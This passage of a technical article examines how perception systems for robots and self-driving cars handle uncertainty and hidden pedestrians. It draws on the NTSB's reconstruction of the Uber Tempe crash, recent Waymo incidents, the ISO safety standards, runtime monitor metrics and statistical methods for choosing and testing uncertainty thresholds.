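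The allowance for delay can be the largest of the five. Dwedar and colleagues allow 1.2 seconds from image to command, a figure they estimated rather than measured. At the highest recorded speed, about 1 metre per second, a robot travels 1.2 metres in that time, which is more than the average distance to a person. At the average speed of 0.09 metres per second, it travels only 11 centimetres.

Before each movement, their system calculates every position the robot could reach in the next 1.5 seconds. It approves the movement only if all these positions avoid the widened obstacles and lie on floor that the camera has shown to be clear. At a stairwell, the second condition blocked every movement, although the system had detected no obstacle.

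The drawback was a lot of waiting. The system withheld movement in 60.2% of its 1,953 decision cycles. Even in an office where nothing else moved, it did so in 43.6% of cycles. These cycles cover only 65 seconds in one laboratory, during which the decision changed 31 times, so the percentages are based on few separate situations. Dwedar and colleagues didn't run the robots without the check, so their results measure the delay but not how many collisions the check prevented.

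### Looking again

Moving the camera can help a great deal, as it did in Yuanzhi He's simulation. Taking another image from the same place helps much less, because whatever caused the first miss is probably still there.

Suppose a detector can't see the person at all in 10% of scenes, and in the rest it misses them 20% of the time, independently on each look. It misses 28% of people on the first look. After three looks it still misses nearly 11%, almost all of them people who are hidden every time. If all misses were independent between looks, it would miss only 0.28³, or about 2%.

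In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) account for missed detections in the guarantee for a robot safety filter. A vision-language model decides which places are unsafe, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign, and the filter changes the robot's commands to keep it out of them. They set aside part of the permitted risk for scenes in which the model can't detect the danger, and assume a cautious detection rate in the others. They report that the system prevented nearly five times as many unsafe plans as simpler methods. But those methods lacked the model's reasoning about context, so the comparison doesn't show how much the allowance for missed detections contributed.

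The guarantee also assumes that the system identifies an unsafe place before the robot enters it. This assumption fails if a pedestrian steps out from behind a van when the car is already too close to stop.

### A label that kept changing

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The sport utility vehicle (SUV) was driving itself at about 45 mph, with one operator on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the system's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

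| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
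| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The system had detected an object more than five seconds before the crash, and only its class was in doubt. But each time the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Uncertainty about the class therefore led the software to disregard the most important evidence, that something was moving across the road towards the SUV's lane.

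The timeline contains labels but no confidence scores, so it doesn't show how uncertain the detector was. But the label changes were a warning, and a monitor could have counted them without any scores. The system would have done better to keep the object's track regardless of its label. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the SUV was about 50 metres away when the label changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the system's own braking limits.

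When the system recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. In terms of the braking rule, Uber gave false alarms great weight and relied on the operator to handle real emergencies.

The SUV was about 22 metres from her when the pause began, and the pause used up most of that distance. On that road, the SUV could have stopped in about 21 metres if its brakes had reached full force at once. Brakes take time to reach full force, so without the pause the SUV would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed than the recorded 39 mph. The system wasn't designed to brake at full force just to make a crash less severe.

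Uber later changed the software to keep an object's track when its label changes and to brake fully even when braking can't prevent a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, the revised system would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Handing over to a person

The Tempe operator got an audible alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to help. She had been looking at her phone and turned back to the road about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also described prolonged inattention as a typical effect of trusting automation. A system that hands over control in an emergency therefore depends on a person who has had little to do until then.

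A stopped car can wait for a person to resolve an uncertain detection, but the person may be wrong. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports, from preliminary NTSB findings, that the assistant answered no. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The taxi was right to stop when it was uncertain, but the wrong answer led it to pass the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

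### A child between parked cars

On 23 January 2026, another driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue of five and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 12 metres before the crash site.

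Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that its system detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports Waymo's claim, based on a computer model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Safety experts replied that reacting quickly isn't the only way to avoid a crash, and that context and judgment matter too.

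A rough estimate from Waymo's figures is that the same braking would have stopped the car before it reached her if it had been travelling at less than about 16 mph when she came into view at the same distance. Braking at a given force over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 289 − 36 = 253, and the square root of 253 is about 16. The estimate is rough because the figures are rounded and a slower car would also have arrived later.

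The preliminary findings give no confidence scores or other measure of the detector's uncertainty. While the SUV hid the girl completely, there was presumably no detection to flag, so only caution about the hidden space could have slowed the car earlier. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the nearby school and the children around it, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The investigation began on 28 January, and The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) still mentioned it on 9 November without reporting a result.

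## What must be shown before a safety decision relies on the signal?

A carmaker that lets an uncertainty flag decide when a car slows down has to show that the flag catches enough dangerous errors, including when objects are hidden. Safety standards describe what this argument must contain but leave the numbers to the manufacturer. Those numbers are hard to get, partly because they require far more separate recordings than the usual public datasets contain.

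### What the standards require

The car safety standard ISO 26262 covers hardware failures and software bugs. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a detector that misplaces a pedestrian because a van hides the legs. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In one example, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake, and the system's limited accuracy is a "performance insufficiency".

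By this definition, a van that hides a pedestrian's legs is a potential triggering condition until the developer shows that it can lead to hazardous behaviour. The developer also needs an acceptance criterion, such as at most one accident in a given number of kilometres, and a validation target, such as a long test drive without hazardous behaviour. The developer can derive limits for individual parts of the car, including the detector, from the acceptance criterion.

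ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends this to systems that use AI. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists its requirements phase by phase. One requires developers to tell the team responsible for the larger system if the AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible inputs. This matters especially for occlusion, because a detector might meet its limit only for pedestrians who are at least half visible.

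Hawkins applies the requirements to a detector for stop signs. The detector must find a sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a nonexistent sign in less than 1% of frames. Hawkins turns these three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector must reach this with 0%, 10% or 50% of the sign obscured, and in various levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight and damage to the sign. The annotated boxes cover the whole sign, including any hidden part.

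A detector can meet a per-frame requirement and still miss the same object in every frame. Suppose a branch hides one stop sign in 20, and the detector misses that sign in every frame but finds the others in every frame. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, the detector meets the 95% requirement, but the car drives past one stop sign in 20 without detecting it.

Covering the conditions is also difficult. Hawkins requires data for every viable combination, and the listed grades allow up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The example includes a robustness curve for haze, where the chosen model keeps its 0.90 up to a haze strength of 0.5, but no curve for obscuration.

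### Uncertainty as a fault detector

Hawkins's example includes a check before detection that can reject images that are too dark or too noisy and trigger a safe state. The example contains no uncertainty signal, but an uncertainty flag could do the same after detection.

In 2020, Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, pointed out that researchers often give safety as a reason for estimating uncertainty but seldom work out how the two are connected. They start from the principle that only a whole vehicle, not a neural network by itself, can be safe or unsafe. They compare the role of uncertainty estimation in the vehicle to that of the diagnostics engineers use for random hardware faults. These diagnostics detect faults while the car is running so that another part of the car can react, but they don't prevent the faults.

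To build one, engineers list the possible faults, then design a way to detect each, and then a reaction. The list needs entries more specific than "false negative", because missing a pedestrian and missing a bicycle may have different consequences. Errors in a box's direction must also be divided by size, because an error of 5 degrees may be tolerable when one of 10 degrees is not.

A fault on such a list is either present or absent, so the uncertainty only needs to be compared with a threshold. Aravantinos and Schlicht therefore think it more promising to measure the share of faults the threshold catches, which ISO 26262 calls diagnostic coverage, than to ask whether an uncertainty of 0.7 is correct. Measuring this share doesn't require knowing the true uncertainty of a single detection, which nobody can observe.

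But diagnostic coverage alone isn't enough, because flagging every detection would catch every fault among them. The evaluation must also count false alarms. The simplification also works only if the car responds to every flag in the same way. A planner that chooses between slowing down and braking hard, as in the previous section, still needs a calibrated probability.

In *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, Henne, Gansloser and colleagues propose a car with two processing paths. Neural networks normally control the driving. When their outputs look unreliable, the car switches to a simpler path without learned components, which only has to carry out manoeuvres such as stopping on the hard shoulder.

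Henne and colleagues tested several uncertainty methods for this purpose by discarding low-confidence inputs and measuring the remaining error and accuracy. Ensembles did best throughout. However, the tests used image classifiers, not detectors, and no method could discard all the unfamiliar images without a large loss of performance. The fallback, like a cross-check between sensors, also can't help when one van blocks every sensor's view.

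### What a monitor gains and costs

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* uses three measures that together cover both caught errors and false alarms. Each is a share of all images:

- Safety gain: the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- Residual hazard: the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- Availability cost: the detector is right and the monitor rejects the image.

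Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate without a monitor.

The study applied these measures to a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported a false one, using a strict IoU threshold of 0.7 to match detections to runways. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the planned range for a landing. Another compared the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. A third compared the detector's internal features with those of correct detections. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three, and all figures are percentages.

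| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image appearance | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Internal features | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors and cut the residual hazard almost in half, but they rejected 40.8% of all images to do it. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 40.8% of the errors. Among the images they accepted, the detector was still wrong 17.7% of the time. The monitor of internal features did better than the others relative to the share of images it rejected. It rejected 10.6% of images and caught 20% of the errors, nearly twice what chance would give. The researchers conclude that the availability is too low for safety-critical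 use.

A residual hazard of zero can be just as misleading. When the researchers blurred the images moderately, the appearance monitor left no residual hazard, but its safety gain of 42.1% and availability cost of 57.9% add up to 100%, which means it rejected every image. The monitor of internal features missed most errors under the strongest artificial noise. The detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and this monitor caught errors on only 4.7%.

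None of these results covers occlusion, because the study's operating conditions require a fully visible runway. They still show that anyone who reports an occlusion flag's residual hazard should also report how many detections the flag marks and what flagging the same number at random would have caught.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Every monitor of this kind depends on a threshold, and a threshold that works on one set of recordings may fail on another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tested this for cars in lidar data. The study used an ensemble of four PointPillars networks, a common type of lidar detector, for each of two datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. The software merges the networks' boxes into one detection if at least three of the four networks detect a car in the same place.

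Each detection gets two uncertainty values:

spatial uncertainty = 1 − average IoU over all pairs of boxes

existence uncertainty = 1 − average score of the four networks

A network that finds no box for an object is given a score of zero. Suppose three of four networks find a car, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the IoUs between their boxes are also 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The spatial uncertainty is one minus the mean IoU, or 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The existence uncertainty is one minus the mean score across all four networks, or 1 − 2.4/4 = 0.4. The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold.

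The threshold is meant to limit the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones. Patel and Jung count a detection as wrong if it doesn't match an annotated car with an IoU of at least 0.5. They calculate this share for each frame and average it over all frames, counting a frame with no accepted detections as zero.

To set the threshold, they use a statistical method called Learn then Test:

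1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds in advance.
2. Start with the lowest, which accepts the fewest detections. Test on the selection data whether the true share of wrong detections could still be above the limit.
3. If the test rules this out with an error probability of at most 5%, move up to the next candidate.
4. Stop at the first candidate that fails, and keep the last one that passed.

Trying a hundred thresholds would normally raise the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this, because the procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, and the probability of that is at most 5%. The selected threshold therefore meets the limit with at least 95% probability. Conformal risk control, by comparison, limits only the average risk over possible calibration sets. Both guarantees hold only for data like the data used for the selection.

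### Moving the threshold to another condition

Patel and Jung then applied each threshold, unchanged, under a different condition. They moved thresholds between near and far cars on both datasets, between clear weather and rain on nuScenes, and between the two datasets, whose detectors were trained separately. For each transfer, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections. A threshold passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the outcome is undecided.

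They fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% before seeing any outcome. They added looser limits of 5% and 10% to find out where the test could reach a decision. There was too little data to select any threshold at 0.1% or 0.01%. Testing the other three limits across eight transfers, two uncertainty values and five random divisions of the data gave 240 outcomes.

When each frame was counted as an independent sample, 168 of the 240 outcomes were decided. At the 10% limit, thresholds set on near cars and applied to far cars, or set in clear weather and applied in rain, failed in at least four of the five divisions for at least one of the two uncertainty values. Thresholds applied in the opposite directions always passed. At the 1% limit, no threshold failed in rain, and only the spatial uncertainty threshold set on nuScenes and applied to KITTI failed in all five divisions.

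The transferred thresholds that passed at 1% accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, and one accepted almost none. Thresholds selected under the same condition accepted a median of at most 33%, so the transfer wasn't the main cause of the loss. On nuScenes, only 39.8% of the annotated cars had a matching detection before any threshold applied. If a threshold accepted 29% of the correct detections across that whole dataset, about 12% of the annotated cars would reach the planner. The nuScenes networks had only half the usual training, so a better detector would lose fewer cars.

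### Why AUROC did not reveal the failure in rain

The table gives the AUROC and the share of wrong detections before any rejection, for transfers in which thresholds failed. The rain figures are for existence uncertainty and the others for spatial uncertainty.

| Transfer | AUROC | Share of wrong detections |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
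| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

In rain, the AUROC rose slightly, but the threshold selected for the 10% limit let through 17% wrong detections per frame, compared with 9% in clear weather. AUROC measures only how well the uncertainty ranks wrong detections above correct ones, so it doesn't depend on how many wrong detections there are.

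In an invented example, a threshold accepts 80% of correct detections and 10% of wrong ones. If 330 of 1,000 detections are wrong, it accepts 536 correct and 33 wrong ones, so 5.8% of the accepted detections are wrong. If 600 of 1,000 are wrong, it accepts 320 correct and 60 wrong ones, so 15.8% are wrong. The ranking is equally good in both cases. In the rain scenes, the wrong detections were also distributed differently over the frames, which raised the average per frame further.

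The scale of spatial uncertainty differed between the datasets. The median for correct detections was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI, so a threshold set on nuScenes was too lenient on KITTI. It accepted about 25% of the wrong detections there, compared with 8% on nuScenes, even though the ranking was better on KITTI.

These comparisons don't show that rain caused the failures. Patel and Jung identified rain by the word "rain" in a scene's description, had only 24 such scenes in daylight, and note that those scenes also differ in location and traffic. The warning about AUROC holds regardless of the cause, and it applies to occlusion. Detections of hidden objects are probably wrong more often than detections of visible ones. A signal could therefore rank errors equally well in both groups, while a threshold chosen mostly on visible objects accepts too many wrong detections of hidden ones.

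According to Patel and Jung, *CUBICS* (2026) estimates performance separately for each operating situation, then averages the estimates, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Like average calibration and average coverage, this weighted average can hide a failure in a rare condition such as heavy occlusion. Patel and Jung searched the lidar detection literature and found no earlier test of whether a threshold selected under one condition meets its limit under another.

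### How many recordings a claim needs

The smallest useful sample follows from a short calculation. Suppose each recording either contains an error or doesn't, and the true share with errors is just above the limit α. The probability that n independent recordings are all free of errors is then close to (1 − α)ⁿ. To rule out luck, this has to be no larger than the permitted error probability δ. Taking logarithms gives

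n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so selecting a threshold takes at least 299 recordings. Testing it takes 368, because Patel and Jung split the 5% between the two ends of the confidence interval, which makes δ = 0.025. The test can't reuse the recordings used for selection, so each condition requires 667 in total.

| Limit on wrong detections | Recordings to select | Recordings to test |
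|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

These minimums apply only if no recording contains an error. If one recording contains an error, a standard binomial test at the 1% limit needs 473 recordings instead of 299.

The formula requires independent samples, and frames from one recording are not independent. If a van hides a pedestrian in one frame, it probably still does in the next. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds and has an annotated frame every half second, so eight scenes supply more than 299 frames but show only eight streets. Suppose the detector fails throughout on one street in 20. The chance that it fails on none of eight random streets is 0.95⁸, or 66%. In that case, anyone who counted frames would claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, although the true rate is 5%.

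The landing study faced the same problem, so it kept all images of a runway together when dividing the training data. Splitting them would have leaked information from one part to the other.

When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decided, all of them passes on nuScenes at the 10% limit. The datasets are too small. The 150 nuScenes scenes gave 68 for selecting and 67 for testing, with at most 12 rain scenes in either group, and KITTI had only 45 drives. So the data don't show whether the thresholds hold in rain and at far distance.

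The frame-based failures still deserve attention because overlap between the two parts of the data doesn't explain them. In a further run, Patel and Jung kept each recording in one part but counted frames as samples, and every transfer that had failed in at least four of the five divisions did so again. The failures still lack a justified level of confidence. Even counting recordings may overstate the evidence, since several nuScenes scenes can come from the same vehicle on the same day.

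For occlusion, the relevant count is of separate encounters with a hidden person. If one recording in ten contains a heavily hidden pedestrian, a 1% limit requires about 6,670 ordinary recordings. Developers may stage such scenes, because a test for one condition doesn't need it to be as common in the data as on the road, but the staged scenes must resemble real ones. Applying a separate 1% limit to each of the 1,728 combinations in Hawkins's example would take over 500,000 recordings for selection alone, so a developer has to decide which conditions matter most.

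### A separate target for missed objects

A system can meet a limit on wrong detections simply by accepting almost no detections. Patel and Jung count a frame without accepted detections as having zero error. If fewer than 1% of frames contain an accepted detection, the system therefore meets a 1% limit even if all of those detections are wrong.

Rejecting a correct detection hides a car from the planner, which can be more dangerous than braking for a car that isn't there. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of annotated cars whose detections must reach the planner. Developers can test this target under the same conditions and with the same kind of confidence interval as the first, using the sample size that its own limit requires.

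This target is especially important for occlusion because an uncertainty threshold that works as intended rejects the detections with the least evidence, including many half-hidden people. Current detectors may also be unable to meet the target at any threshold. On CityPersons, the best detector in the earlier comparison missed about a third of the pedestrians who were less than 65% visible. A threshold can only increase that share, because it only removes detections.

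Keeping flagged detections instead of discarding them could ease the conflict. The limit would then apply to unflagged wrong detections, and flagging a correct detection would cause some delay rather than a missed object.

### Testing an occlusion flag

Patel and Jung leave occlusion to future work, but their method, combined with the safety measures above, suggests how a developer could test an occlusion flag:

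1. Name the fault and the hazard it can lead to. An example is a box that leaves out more than 20 centimetres of a pedestrian beside a parked van, so that the car passes too close.
2. Define grades of occlusion without using the detector's output, for example from a second camera. False detections need a separate rule, because an object that doesn't exist has no visible fraction. Patel and Jung met this problem with distance and had to use the position of the predicted box.
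3. Before looking at any results, fix the error probability, what counts as one sample, and two limits: one for wrong detections without a flag and one for missed objects.
4. Collect enough independent encounters for each grade. If the safety argument relies on three grades at once, the 5% error probability has to cover all three. At a 1% limit, this raises the minimum for testing from 368 to 477 encounters per grade.
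5. Select the threshold on one set of recordings and test it on another. Also test the threshold that was selected on visible objects, since the car may not know which objects are hidden.
6. Report safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost for each grade, next to the figures for random flags.

Suppose a test covers 400 separate encounters, each with one heavily occluded pedestrian. The detector finds nobody in 100 of them. In the other 300 it reports a box, and 60 of these boxes are wrong. The uncertainty signal flags 45 of the wrong boxes and 48 of the correct ones. These numbers are invented, but the miss rate is not far from those measured on real streets.

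The flag catches 75% of the wrong boxes, well above the 31% that random flags would catch. But it catches only 28% of all 160 errors, because only boxes can be flagged and 100 of the errors are people without a box. Of the 207 boxes without a flag, 15 (7%) are wrong. The safety gain is 11%, the residual hazard 29% and the availability cost 12%. A developer who reported only the 75% would leave out that the detector still fails in more than a quarter of these encounters.

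If the threshold passes and enough detections of people reach the planner, the developer can use it for that grade of occlusion. If it fails, one remedy is a separate threshold for hidden objects. The car then has to recognize occlusion while driving, and any mistakes it makes in doing so count toward the permitted error rate. A single threshold that passes for both visible and hidden objects avoids this problem but may flag more of the visible ones. Patel and Jung tried a common threshold for near and far cars. It never failed, but it kept fewer of the correct near detections than a threshold selected for near cars.

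The manufacturer can also add another safeguard, such as tracking, or restrict where the car may drive. If the result is inconclusive, Patel and Jung recommend recording more data and treating the condition as unverified until then. For a car passing a row of parked vans, this would mean choosing a speed that is safe even if the flag is never raised.
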